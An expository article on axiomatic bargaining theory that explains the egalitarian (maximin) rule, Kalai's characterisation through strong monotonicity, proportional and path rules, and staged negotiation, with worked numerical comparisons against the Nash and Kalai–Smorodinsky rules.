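# Axiomatic characterisations of the maximin rule for bargaining problems

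## What is a bargaining problem, and what does the maximin rule choose?

A bargaining problem is a situation in which a group of people can all gain by reaching an agreement but have conflicting interests in which agreement it is. Examples include a union and an employer settling a wage, or two countries negotiating a tariff. The mathematician John Nash founded the axiomatic theory of bargaining in 1950. It describes these situations using only utilities (numbers that represent how much each person values each outcome), and its aim is to find a general rule for picking an agreement. The maximin rule, which most of the bargaining literature calls the egalitarian rule, picks the agreement that makes the smallest individual gain as large as possible. Its best-known competitors are the Nash rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the utilitarian rule. Economists compare these rules mainly through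 theorems showing that a particular rule is the only one with a certain list of properties.

### From a negotiation to a set of points

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) illustrates the model with a small barter example. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They have no money, and each good has a known utility to each of them. The pen, for instance, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If they fail to agree, both keep their own goods, which are worth 12 to Bill and 6 to Jack. If Bill trades everything except the box for the pen, the toy and the knife, he ends up with goods worth 24 and Jack with goods worth 11, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If the swap leaves out the knife, Bill gains 6 and Jack gains 7. Each possible swap can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the two gains, and the rest of the analysis uses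 only these points.

A bargaining problem for a group of n people is a pair (S, d). The feasible set S contains every utility vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) that the group can reach by agreement, and the disagreement point d is the utility vector that results if they reach no agreement. Person i's gain at x is xᵢ − dᵢ. As Kıbrıs points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (2008), an outcome in S requires everyone's consent, whereas any one person can bring about d by refusing. Because the model includes only S and d, two negotiations that share both get the same outcome, however much they differ physically. Economists call this welfarism, and critics of cooperative game theory have objected to it.

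The standard model requires S to be closed and bounded, which guarantees that a continuous quantity such as the product of the gains has a maximum in S. S must also contain a point at which everyone gains, since otherwise there is nothing to bargain over. The remaining conditions concern the shape of S.

S is convex if the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. Nash assumed this because people can agree to gamble. If Bill and Jack toss a fair coin over whether the knife goes into the deal, Bill's expected gain is 9 and Jack's is 6, halfway between the two swaps above. This argument relies on the kind of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, for which a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

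S is comprehensive if, whenever x is feasible, so is every y that lies between d and x in each coordinate. This means the group can discard utility, which is usually a mild assumption because people can decline or waste a benefit.

S is strictly comprehensive if, in addition, whenever a feasible point y gives somebody more than x and nobody less, some feasible point gives everybody more than x. One person's surplus can therefore always be passed on, at some rate, to the others. In a drawing, the outer boundary of S never runs parallel to an axis. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, defends this as a natural setting for bargaining because it models the case where every player always wants more of the good being bargained over.

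### Rules, axioms and characterisations

A rule is a function F that picks one outcome F(S, d) in S for every bargaining problem (S, d). It can be read as a prediction or as a recommendation. Nash meant it as a prediction of what two highly rational people, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes, should expect to get. Read as a recommendation, the rule gives the outcome a fair arbitrator would propose. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, mention a committee devising an arbitration scheme and a benevolent planner with no personal stake in the result. The egalitarian rule is easier to defend as a recommendation than as a prediction, because it compares one person's gain with another's, and self-interested negotiators need not care about that comparison.

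An axiom is a property that a rule may or may not have. In *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Thomson (2022) calls an axiom punctual if it constrains the outcome of each problem separately, and relational if it links the outcomes of two related problems. Of the basic axioms below, the Pareto axioms and symmetry are punctual and the invariance axioms are relational.

- Weak Pareto optimality: no feasible outcome makes everyone better off than the chosen one. Without it, a rule could leave the group at a point that all of its members would vote to abandon.
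- Pareto optimality: no feasible outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The extra strength stops a rule from wasting a benefit that would cost the others nothing.
- Symmetry: if S and d stay the same however the people trade places, everyone gets the same. For Nash this expressed equality of bargaining skill; for an arbitrator, it means that nothing in the problem gives a ground for favouring anyone.
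- Translation invariance: if we add a constant zᵢ to all of person i's utilities, disagreement included, then person i's outcome rises by zᵢ too, so that F(S + z, d + z) = F(S, d) + z. The zero of a utility scale is a convention, like the zero of the Celsius scale, and should not affect anybody's gain.
- Scale invariance: if we replace each person's utility xᵢ by aᵢxᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ positive, the outcome changes by the same conversion. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent a person's preferences equally well after any such change, so the agreement should not depend on which version the analyst happened to write down.

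Translation invariance is the special case of scale invariance in which every aᵢ equals 1. The egalitarian rule satisfies translation invariance but not scale invariance.

A characterisation is a theorem stating that one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a given list of axioms and that no other rule does. Checking that the rule satisfies the axioms is usually routine. Proving uniqueness is harder, but it makes the theorem useful in an argument, because anyone who rejects the rule must also reject at least one of the axioms. Nash's paper contains the first such theorem for bargaining, which shows that only the Nash rule satisfies its axioms. Kalai's (1977) *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* characterises the egalitarian rule, and its decisive axiom is that nobody may lose when the feasible set grows.

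Each characterisation also applies to a particular class of problems, and changing the class can change which axioms are needed. Kalai's result characterises the proportional rules, which fix the ratios between people's gains in advance. The egalitarian rule is the one that gives everyone equal gains. One version of the result, for comprehensive feasible sets, includes a continuity axiom, which requires that if a sequence of problems approaches a limit, their outcomes approach the outcome of the limit. Carvalho proved that continuity follows from the other axioms if all the feasible sets are strictly comprehensive. For sets that are only comprehensive, Carvalho constructs a discontinuous rule that satisfies all the other axioms, so the continuity axiom is still needed.

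### The egalitarian rule, the maximin set and leximin

The egalitarian rule picks the highest feasible point at which everyone's gain is equal:

E(S, d) = d + t · (1, …, 1), where t is the largest number for which this point lies in S.

With two people, the egalitarian rule chooses the last point of S on the 45-degree line going up from d. This is sensible if S is comprehensive, but it may not be otherwise. For example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 2) is convex but not comprehensive. If d = (0, 0), the 45-degree line meets the triangle only at the origin, so the rule gives both people nothing, although they could have had 3 and 2.

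One source of the idea is the difference principle, which John Rawls argued for in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and which holds that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. Saglam credits Rawls with recommending the egalitarian solution, but the link is looser than that. Rawls's principle concerns the distribution of social primary goods such as income and opportunity, whereas the bargaining rule compares gains in utility. Shenoy and Martin (1983) do, however, describe Rawls's original position as a hypothetical bargaining situation.

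People often describe the egalitarian rule as "maximise the smallest gain". Kıbrıs, for example, gives both the 45-degree construction and a formula that maximises min(xᵢ − dᵢ) over the points of S at which nobody falls below d. These two definitions can give different results. Let S be the rectangle of all points (x, y) with x between 0 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, and let d = (0, 0). Person 2 can never gain more than 1, so the smallest gain is at most 1, and every point (x, 1) with x from 1 to 2 achieves that maximum. The maximin set is this whole segment, but the egalitarian rule picks only the endpoint (1, 1). This point is weakly Pareto optimal, since no feasible point gives both people more than 1, but it is not Pareto optimal, because person 1 could have 2 without person 2 getting less.

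The leximin rule removes the waste by maximising the smallest gain, then the second smallest among the remaining candidates, and so on. On the rectangle it picks (2, 1). So the phrase "maximin rule" can refer to a segment or to either of its ends. Theorems about one do not automatically hold for the others, and the leximin rule needs its own axioms.

On strictly comprehensive sets, the egalitarian, maximin and leximin rules all choose the same point. Let e be the egalitarian point, where everyone gains t, the largest equal gain that is feasible. Suppose another feasible point y also gives everyone at least t. Then y gives somebody more than e does and nobody less, so by strict comprehensiveness there is a feasible point at which everyone gains more than t. Lowering every gain at that point to the smallest one gives a feasible point with equal gains above t, which contradicts the definition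 of t. Hence e is the only point in the maximin set, and leximin selects it too, because leximin always selects from that set. If S is comprehensive but has a flat stretch, as the rectangle does, the maximin set still contains the egalitarian point but may contain others as well.

In Nash's barter example, the egalitarian rule chooses the point (6.75, 6.75), where Bill and Jack gain equally, on the part of the boundary between (12, 5) and (6, 7). They reach it by swapping everything in the large swap except the knife, which they assign by a lottery that lets Jack keep it with probability 7/8. The Nash rule has them make the full swap, including the knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

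### Four rules on one problem

The other three rules also have short formulas.

The Nash rule picks the point of S that maximises the product of the gains (x₁ − d₁) · … · (xₙ − dₙ) among the points that leave nobody below d.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) characterised the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The rule uses the ideal point a, whose i-th coordinate is the highest utility person i could get without anyone falling below d. It picks d + r · (a − d), where r is the largest number for which this point lies in S, so everyone gets the same fraction of their best possible gain. Ties raise the same issue here as for the egalitarian rule. *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (2025) compares the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with one that maximises the smallest of these fractions. The two differ only in that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule breaks ties in favour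 of equal fractions.

The utilitarian rule picks the point of S at which x₁ + … + xₙ is largest. Several points may tie. The sum does not depend on d, so the chosen point can leave someone worse off than disagreement would. Restricting the choice to points that leave nobody below d prevents this.

For a comparison, let d = (0, 0) and let S be the set with corners (0, 0), (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 6). Its outer boundary has two straight pieces. Between (0, 6) and (6, 4), person 2 gives up 1 unit for every 3 that person 1 gains, so y = 6 − x/3. Between (6, 4) and (12, 0), person 2 gives up 2 units for every 3, so y = 8 − 2x/3. Neither piece is parallel to an axis, so S is strictly comprehensive, and the maximin set is a single point, which the egalitarian rule and leximin also choose.

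Equal gains require x = 6 − x/3, which gives the egalitarian outcome (4.5, 4.5). The Nash rule maximises the product of the gains. This product rises along the first piece, and on the second it is 8x − 2x²/3, which peaks at x = 6, so the rule picks the corner (6, 4). For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the ideal point is (12, 6), and the line from the origin to it, y = x/2, meets the second piece at x = 48/7, where each person gets 4/7 of their best possible gain. The sum of utilities rises along both pieces because person 1 always gains more units than person 2 loses, so the utilitarian rule picks (12, 0).

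| Rule | Outcome | Smallest gain | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (4.5, 4.5) | 4.5 | 9 |
| Nash | (6, 4) | 4 | 10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (48/7, 24/7) ≈ (6.86, 3.43) | about 3.43 | about 10.29 |
| Utilitarian | (12, 0) | 0 | 12 |

In this problem, moving from the egalitarian to the utilitarian outcome adds 3 units to the total and takes away everything person 2 had gained. Whether "3 units" means anything depends on scale invariance. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff t that the country will charge on imports from the Union. The Union's utility is 1 − t, the country's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The Nash and egalitarian rules both set the tariff at 1/2. Doubling the Union's utility numbers does not change its preferences. The Nash rule still sets the tariff at 1/2, but the egalitarian rule moves it to 2/3,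 where 2(1 − t) equals t.

The same thing happens in the problem with four corners. If we halve person 1's numbers, the corners become (0, 0), (6, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 6), and the egalitarian rule picks (24/7, 24/7). In the old units that is (48/7, 24/7), the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. The two match because halving makes the two people's best possible gains equal, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the egalitarian rule applied after a rescaling that does this. The utilitarian outcome also changes, to (3, 4), or (6, 4) in the old units. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes stay the same in the old units.

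Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sees a conceptual divide here at the core of bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules fit the view that utility numbers have no meaning beyond the preferences they encode. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules fit the view that the numbers measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Applying the egalitarian rule to Bill and Jack requires assuming that a unit of Bill's utility is the same size as a unit of Jack's, whereas Nash explicitly treated the two scales as arbitrary.

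## Why must the rule be egalitarian if nobody may lose from new options?

Anyone who uses the egalitarian rule has to compare one person's gains with another's. The best-known argument for doing so starts from strong monotonicity, a condition that does not refer to equality. It requires that nobody gets less when the group's options expand. Formally, if T and S are feasible sets with the same disagreement point d, and T lies inside S, then Fᵢ(T, d) ≤ Fᵢ(S, d) for every person i, where Fᵢ is the payoff the rule gives person i. Suppose a firm and its workers split the proceeds of one product, and the firm then finds a second product to sell. Under strong monotonicity, neither the workers nor the owners may get less than they would have from the first product alone.

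Kalai introduced strong monotonicity, and Kıbrıs gives the resulting theorem in its standard form. On standard problems with a convex and comprehensive S, a rule satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, translation invariance and strong monotonicity if and only if it is the egalitarian rule. Kalai's own list omits translation invariance because he placed the disagreement point at the origin, which imposes that axiom implicitly, as Rachmilevitch points out in *Step-by-Step Negotiations and Utilitarianism* (2021).

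The egalitarian rule satisfies the axioms. The first three follow from its formula, given that S is comprehensive. Strong monotonicity holds because the rule selects the last feasible point on a fixed line from d, and enlarging S cannot move that point closer to d.

### The proof for two people

Let F be any rule that satisfies the four axioms. Translation invariance lets us move d to (0, 0) without changing anybody's gain. Let (t, t) be the egalitarian point of S.

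The square Q with corners (0, 0), (t, 0), (t, t) and (0, t) lies inside S because S is comprehensive. Q stays the same if the two people swap places, so by symmetry F gives them equal amounts. By weak Pareto optimality that amount is t, since at any smaller equal amount both could still gain. Since S contains Q, strong monotonicity guarantees each person at least t in S.

If (t, t) is Pareto optimal in S, no other point of S gives both people at least t, so the proof is finished. This covers the running example with corners (0, 0), (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 6). Its square has side 4.5, so F must pick (4.5, 4.5).

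In the other case, the boundary has a flat stretch at the egalitarian point. In the rectangle where person 1 can gain up to 2 and person 2 up to 1, the egalitarian point is (1, 1), and we know only that F gives person 2 exactly 1 and person 1 at least 1. Suppose F gave person 1 more than 1, say 1.5. We enlarge the rectangle by adding the points (1.2, 1.2) and (0, 1.2), along with all lotteries between them and the old points. The egalitarian point of the enlarged set is (1.2, 1.2), which is Pareto optimal because the new flat top ends there. By the case we have already proved, F picks (1.2, 1.2) from the enlarged set. The expansion has then reduced person 1's gain from 1.5 to 1.2, which contradicts strong monotonicity. For any other excess over 1, the same construction works with a point (1 + δ, 1 + δ), where δ is positive and smaller than the excess. So F picks (1, 1) from the rectangle.

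With more than two people, the argument uses a cube instead of the square. For the flat case, we can enclose S in slightly larger strictly comprehensive sets, on which F must be egalitarian, and then let these sets shrink to S.

In the proof, the square inside S determines the answer, and the rest of S has no effect. In the running example, person 1 could get as much as 12 and person 2 only 6, but the square does not reflect this difference, so it does not affect the answer.

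### Dropping one axiom at a time

None of the four axioms is redundant. Without weak Pareto optimality, a rule can give everyone only a fixed fraction of their gains at the egalitarian point. Saglam (2012), in *A simple axiomatization of the egalitarian solution*, calls these rules contracted egalitarian solutions. With a fraction of one half, the solution to the running example is (2.25, 2.25). With a fraction of zero, the group always stays at the disagreement point, so nobody ever loses from new options.

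Without translation invariance, the division can depend on how good people's fallback positions are. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) constructs such a rule. It divides gains equally if the two disagreement utilities are close, and otherwise gives the person with the higher one twice the gain of the other. In the running example with d = (0, 0), the gains are (4.5, 4.5). If 1 is added to all of person 1's utilities, including the disagreement utility, and a difference of 1 does not count as close, the gains change to about (6.86, 3.43). For a fixed d, the rule's solutions all lie on one increasing line from d, so it is strongly monotonic. It also has some appeal as a description of real bargaining, where a strong outside option often helps. The theorem excludes it only because translation invariance makes the zero of each person's scale arbitrary.

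If we drop strong monotonicity, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both fit, since each can cut somebody's share when the feasible set grows.

Without symmetry, a larger family of rules is possible. The most extreme is the dictatorial rule, which gives one person as much as possible and leaves everyone else at the disagreement point. With person 1 as dictator, the running example gives (12, 0). No expansion hurts person 2, who is already at the disagreement point. Kıbrıs also classes the serial dictatorial rule as strongly monotonic. That rule first maximises person 1's utility and then, among the outcomes that are best for person 1, maximises person 2's. On sets with a flat boundary, however, it is not monotonic. It picks (2, 1) from the rectangle above. If we add the option (3, 0) and the lotteries that come with it, the rule picks (3, 0), and person 2's utility falls from 1 to 0.

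### Weights and paths

The proportional rules lie between equality and dictatorship. Each of them fixes a vector p of positive weights and picks

F(S, d) = d + t · p, where t is the largest number for which this point lies in S.

With weights (3, 1), person 1 gains three units for every unit person 2 gains, and the outcome in the running example is (8, 2.67). Thomson notes in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Kalai's definition allows only positive weights. A weight of zero for person 2 would give the dictatorial rule.

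To characterise this family, Kalai replaced symmetry with two other axioms. Strong individual rationality requires everyone to end up strictly above the disagreement point, which excludes dictators. Homogeneity requires that, with d at the origin, multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number multiplies the outcome by that number. This is much weaker than scale invariance, which allows a different multiplier for each person.

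The two-person proof again fits small sets inside S. Let Δ be the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let p be the point that F picks from it. Weak Pareto optimality puts p on the slanted edge, and strong individual rationality makes both of its coordinates positive. By homogeneity, F picks r · p from the triangle r times as large.

Take any S, and let t · p be the last point of S on the line through p. Choose r slightly smaller than t and a small positive number η. Draw the set A with corners (0, 0), (rp₁ + η, 0), r · p and (0, rp₂ + η). A lies inside the triangle of size r, so by strong monotonicity F gives nobody more in A than r · p does. The boundary of A slopes on both sides of r · p, so at any lower point both people could still gain. Hence F picks r · p from A. If η is small enough, A also lies inside S, so F gives each person at least as much in S as r · p does.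 Since r can be as close to t as we like, the same holds for t · p. The argument for flat boundaries, with the added point moved out along p instead of along the 45-degree line, completes the proof.

The proof uses homogeneity only to place the points chosen from triangles of different sizes on one straight line. Without it, these points can trace out a curve. Strong monotonicity still prevents anybody's utility from falling along the curve, and where the curve rises for both people, the same fitting argument shows that F picks the last point of the curve in S. Rules of this kind are called monotone path rules, and William Thomson and Roger Myerson examined them in *Monotonicity and Independence Axioms* (1980). Such a rule fixes in advance a path that starts at d and along which nobody's utility falls, then picks the last point of the path in S.

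For example, the two people could gain equally until each has 2, after which person 2 gains three units for every unit person 1 gains. In the running example, this path meets the boundary at (3, 5). One could defend this rule as a policy that first covers both people's equal basic needs and then favours person 2, perhaps because person 2 has dependants. But the rule violates homogeneity. If we halve both people's utilities, so that the corners become (0, 0), (6, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 3), the path ends at (2.1, 2.3), whereas homogeneity requires half of (3, 5), which is (1.5, 2.5).

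In Kalai's theorem, weak Pareto optimality and strong monotonicity together require the group to follow some path, and translation invariance requires the same path from every disagreement point. Symmetry then places the path on the 45-degree line. Equality therefore comes entirely from symmetry, applied to utility numbers that someone has already declared comparable. If an analyst first halves person 1's numbers, the theorem still holds, but the 45-degree line in the new units is a line with weights (2, 1) in the old ones.

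Symmetry commits the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules to much less, because they also satisfy scale invariance, under which the symmetry of a square does not show who is better off. Strong monotonicity conflicts with scale invariance. If a path contains a point (x, y) with both coordinates positive, scale invariance requires it to contain (ax, by) for all positive a and b. These are all the points with both coordinates positive, and no path can contain them all. The only remaining paths are the axes, which give the dictatorships. In *Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement*, Kıbrıs and Tapkı (2010) try to avoid this conflict by letting the disagreement payoffs depend on who breaks off the talks. On that wider class of problems, they also arrive at monotone path rules.

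### Negotiating in stages

Kalai's paper contains another route to the same rules. Suppose a group first bargains over a limited set T, whose agreement then becomes the disagreement point when the group bargains over the whole of S. The axiom of step-by-step negotiation requires that this detour make no difference:

F(S, d) = F(S, F(T, d)) whenever T lies inside S and S still contains a point that everyone prefers to F(T, d).

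In the running example, let T be the triangle with corners (0, 0), (8, 0) and (0, 4). The egalitarian rule picks (2.67, 2.67) from T. Both people then gain a further 1.83 and reach (4.5, 4.5), the same outcome as in a single negotiation.

The Nash rule picks (4, 2) from T. In the second stage it maximises (x − 4)(y − 2) over the points of S that give neither player less than (4, 2) does. On the boundary piece y = 8 − 2x/3, this product is (x − 4)(6 − 2x/3), which is largest at x = 6.5. The final agreement is (6.5, 3.67), whereas a single negotiation gives (6, 4). Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the agreement shifts in the other direction, from (6.86, 3.43) in one negotiation to (6.78, 3.48) in two.

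| Rule | Outcome in T | Final outcome in two stages | Outcome in one stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (2.67, 2.67) | (4.5, 4.5) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| Nash | (4, 2) | (6.5, 3.67) | (6, 4) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (4, 2) | (6.78, 3.48) | (6.86, 3.43) |

Under the Nash rule, person 1 would want to settle T first and person 2 would want to avoid that. They would have to agree on an agenda before bargaining over anything else, and the theory has no rule for resolving that dispute. A group that uses a proportional rule has no such dispute. The rule always divides gains in the same ratio, so bargaining in stages leads to the same outcome as bargaining all at once.

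Strong monotonicity follows almost immediately from the staged negotiation axiom. If F(T, d) becomes the new disagreement point and nobody accepts less than their disagreement payoff, everybody gets at least F(T, d). So staged negotiation, together with weak Pareto optimality, symmetry and translation invariance, also leads to the egalitarian rule.

The staged axiom is stronger than strong monotonicity, though. The earlier path, which gives equal gains up to 2 each and then favours person 2, satisfies strong monotonicity but fails the staged axiom. In one negotiation it leads to (3, 5). If the group first settles the square with corner (2, 2), it restarts the path from there, makes equal gains up to (4, 4), and ends at (4.2, 4.6). Because bent paths fail the staged axiom, homogeneity need not be a separate assumption.

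The contracted rules also fail, except for the fractions 0 and 1. Saglam writes that they all become admissible if we drop weak Pareto optimality from the staged version of Kalai's theorem, but the rule that gives everyone half of the egalitarian gain is a counterexample. In the running example, this rule picks (2.25, 2.25) in one negotiation. If the group settles the triangle T first, it reaches (1.33, 1.33), and then each person gains half of the remaining distance to 4.5, which brings the group to (2.92, 2.92).

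The axiom is strong because T can be any set inside S. *Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) compares it with a milder condition called time consistency. In the paper's model, the issues come up in a given order, so the feasible sets grow over time in a known way. Time consistency requires only that restarting from an agreement reached along this agenda leads to the same later agreements. Together with efficiency, symmetry, invariance to each person's scale and a continuity condition, it yields a single rule. At each moment, this rule divides the new gains equally, converting between people's utilities at the rate at which they can currently trade them along the boundary. If the sets grow as ever larger copies of T, where person 1 gains two units for each unit that person 2 gives up, the agreement moves along the line through (2, 1).

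So equal division returns with a fixed agenda, but it no longer depends on any outside comparison of utilities. One fixed set of weights requires the outcome to be the same for every possible agenda. Whether that requirement is reasonable depends on the setting. In an annual wage round, the order of issues is more or less given, so time consistency seems enough. In a peace negotiation, each side can try to choose which issue comes first, so independence of the agenda matters much more.

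Rachmilevitch's 2021 paper relaxes the staged axiom in another way, to monotone step-by-step negotiation. This weaker axiom, weak Pareto optimality and several classical axioms together allow only the egalitarian rule and the utilitarian rule restricted to points that leave nobody below d. The full staged axiom excludes the utilitarian rule, which can lower one person's utility when a more productive option for someone else appears.

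### Gradual agreements and a single axiom

In *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, Rachmilevitch starts from people who do not yet know which problem they face. Suppose two partners are waiting to hear about a licence. Their feasible set is T without it and S with it, where S contains T. If their talks collapse while they wait, they both fall back to d. They could protect themselves with an interim contract that raises both fallback utilities to some d′, but if d′ affects the final bargain, each partner has a reason to fight over the contract. The axiom of interim improvement requires that a harmless contract always exist, meaning a d′ in T that is better than d for everyone and leaves the outcome unchanged in both T and S.

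For the egalitarian rule, such contracts are easy to find. With the triangle T and the running example S, any d′ = (s, s) with s between 0 and 2.67 works. The Nash rule has no such contract for this pair. Its outcome in T stays at (4, 2) only if the interim point lies on the line (2s, s), but any move along this line changes its outcome in S. At d′ = (2, 1), for instance, its outcome in S is (6.25, 3.83) instead of (6, 4), so person 2 would refuse to sign.

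Rachmilevitch characterises the proportional rules by interim improvement and three mild axioms, which are individual rationality (nobody ends up below d), translation invariance, and continuity in the feasible set. The theorem applies to compact comprehensive sets, whether or not they are convex. The proof first applies interim improvement repeatedly, each time moving the fallback upwards without changing the outcome in S or T. When S and T are strictly comprehensive, this can continue until the fallback reaches the boundary of T. By individual rationality the outcome in T is never below the fallback, so at the boundary the two coincide. The outcome in S is therefore the same whether the group starts at d or at F(T, d), which is the staged axiom.

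Homogeneity then follows from comparing triangles of different sizes. Suppose the group settles a triangle of size r and then turns to one of size 2r. The part of the larger triangle that improves on the first agreement is an exact copy of the smaller triangle, so the second step repeats the first. The axioms also imply weak Pareto optimality.

One might object that the partners could sign two contracts, one for each outcome of the licence application. Rachmilevitch replies that such contracts take effect only after the partners learn the outcome, so they offer no protection during the wait. This reply is a persuasive argument for an interim contract, but it explains less well why a good rule must always allow one that leaves the final bargain unchanged. Two partners might accept a small shift in that bargain in return for insurance.

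Saglam reduced the egalitarian characterisation to one axiom, symmetric decomposition. For two people with d = (0, 0), let m be the smaller of their highest possible gains, and let c = (βm/2, βm/2) for some fixed β between 0 and 1. The axiom requires that F(S) equal c plus whatever F picks from the part of S that lies above c, with c as the new origin. The group can therefore give both people the same small amount first and then solve the rest of the problem, without changing the outcome.

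In the running example with β = 1, the highest possible gains are 12 and 6, so the first step gives each person 3. From (3, 3), person 1 could gain a further 4.5 and person 2 a further 2, so the next step gives each person 1. The sequence continues through (4, 4), (4.33, 4.33) and (4.44, 4.44), and its distance to (4.5, 4.5) shrinks by a factor of three at each step. F(S) has to lie above all these points, and (4.5, 4.5) is the only feasible point that does.

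The argument works on strictly comprehensive sets, but Saglam states the theorem for all comprehensive sets, where it fails because leximin also satisfies the axiom. On the rectangle with sides 2 and 1, again with β = 1, the payments are 0.5 each, then 0.25 each, and so on. Their total converges to (1, 1), where person 2 has nothing further to gain. Person 1 could still gain up to 1, and the axiom does not settle whether person 1 gets it. The leximin outcome (2, 1) therefore satisfies the axiom. After the first payment, the remaining rectangle has sides 1.5 and 0.5, the leximin outcome is its corner, and the two parts add up to (2, 1). The same holds in general, since giving everybody an equal amount in advance does not change which outcome is best for the worst off, or for the next worst off. A continuity axiom would exclude leximin and repair the theorem.

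Even with that repair, the theorem assumes no less than Kalai's does. Saglam acknowledges that the single axiom embeds symmetry and weak Pareto optimality. The equality comes from the equal payment c, and the efficiency comes from repeating that payment until nothing remains. The axiom is most useful as a description of a procedure that a group could follow without calculating the final outcome in advance.

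### Strong monotonicity as solidarity

Economists often defend strong monotonicity as an expression of solidarity. When good fortune enlarges what a group can do, its members should share the benefit, or at least none of them should lose. Strong monotonicity also removes a bad incentive, since anyone who could lose from a new option has a reason to hide it or to vote against looking for it. A cooperative that uses a strongly monotonic rule can search for improvements without first working out whom they would hurt.

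The idea extends beyond bargaining problems, in which nobody gains unless everybody agrees. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, study games in which smaller coalitions can also reach agreements. They define egalitarian solutions, which compensate the members of a coalition equally for cooperating when utilities are compared across people. Given some other weak axioms, these are again the only monotonic solutions.

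Strong monotonicity is a weaker fairness condition than the word "solidarity" suggests. The dictatorial rule satisfies it, and so does the rule that always leaves everybody at the disagreement point. The axiom ensures that nobody loses from new options, however little the rule gave them before. It produces a fair result only when symmetry guarantees equal treatment in the small symmetric problems.

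Another objection is that the axiom applies regardless of who discovered the new options or who can use them better. In the running example, the egalitarian outcome is (4.5, 4.5). Suppose person 1 discovers an option worth 120 to person 1 and nothing to person 2. With lotteries, the feasible set becomes the triangle with corners (0, 0), (120, 0) and (0, 6), and the egalitarian rule now picks (5.71, 5.71). Both people gain the same amount, although person 1 made the discovery and could use it far better.

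The agreement (30, 4.5) is also feasible. It raises person 1 from 4.5 to 30 and leaves person 2 with the same 4.5 as before. This should be acceptable if solidarity means only that no actual change will make a member worse off. But the axiom, combined with the other three, excludes this agreement because both people would have received 5.71 from the square with corner (5.71, 5.71). Person 2 therefore gets 5.71 because of what would have happened in a square the two never faced.

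Rachmilevitch discusses an objection of this kind to interim improvement. The axiom is motivated by uncertainty, but it applies to any two nested sets with the same d, including sets that have nothing to do with each other. He accepts the criticism as legitimate but replies that it applies equally to every axiom motivated by a bargaining process, including staged negotiation. This reply shows only that familiar axioms share the problem.

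A better defence is that a rule gives each problem one outcome, whatever its history. If the group honours only promises about options it actually had, the outcome in the large triangle depends on which options came first. The point (30, 4.5) is acceptable if the group started from the running example. If it started from the square, person 2 was promised at least 5.71, so (30, 4.5) breaks the promise. Two groups with identical options would then get different agreements, and members could gain by influencing the order of discoveries. An arbitrator who wants one answer for each problem, and also wants nobody to lose whatever the order of discoveries, has to compare all the nested sets, including those that never arise. The objection still holds for a group that is content to let history affect the outcome.

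How much the axiom demands also depends on what the group divides. Many pairs of nested utility sets do not correspond to any simple increase in resources. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) considers people with equal rights to a stock of goods and asks whether everyone benefits when the stock grows. With two people and a single good, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules also pass this test, so the requirement that neither person lose gives no reason to prefer the egalitarian rule. This result does not extend to all division problems.

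## How do the axioms behind the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules differ?

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules violate only strong monotonicity among the four axioms in Kalai's theorem, but they satisfy scale invariance. Many rules combine scale invariance with symmetry and weak Pareto optimality. Nash singled out his rule by adding contraction independence, which requires a group to keep its chosen point if the feasible set shrinks but still contains that point. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this axiom with a limited form of monotonicity.

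### Nash's theorem

On convex problems, the Nash rule is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence. Kıbrıs states the theorem with full Pareto optimality, but Nash assumed only that the two people never settle on a point that both could improve on. Nash also had no separate axiom of scale invariance. He set each person's utility of disagreement at zero and left the unit of each scale open, so the proof can use any convenient units.

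The Nash rule, which picks the point with the largest product of gains, satisfies the axioms. Changing one person's unit multiplies every product by the same number, so the same point still has the largest product. Removing other points doesn't change this either. A convex set has only one point with the largest product, and in a symmetric set that point must have equal coordinates because its mirror image has the same product.

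To show uniqueness, let F be any rule that satisfies the axioms, and take the running example S with corners (0, 0), (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 6), where the Nash outcome is (6, 4). Dividing person 1's utilities by 6 and person 2's by 4 changes the corners to (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5), and the Nash outcome to (1, 1). No feasible point now has coordinates that add up to more than 2, so S lies inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This triangle is symmetric, so F picks (1, 1) from it. Since S contains (1, 1), F also picks (1, 1) from S by contraction independence, which is (6, 4) in the original units.

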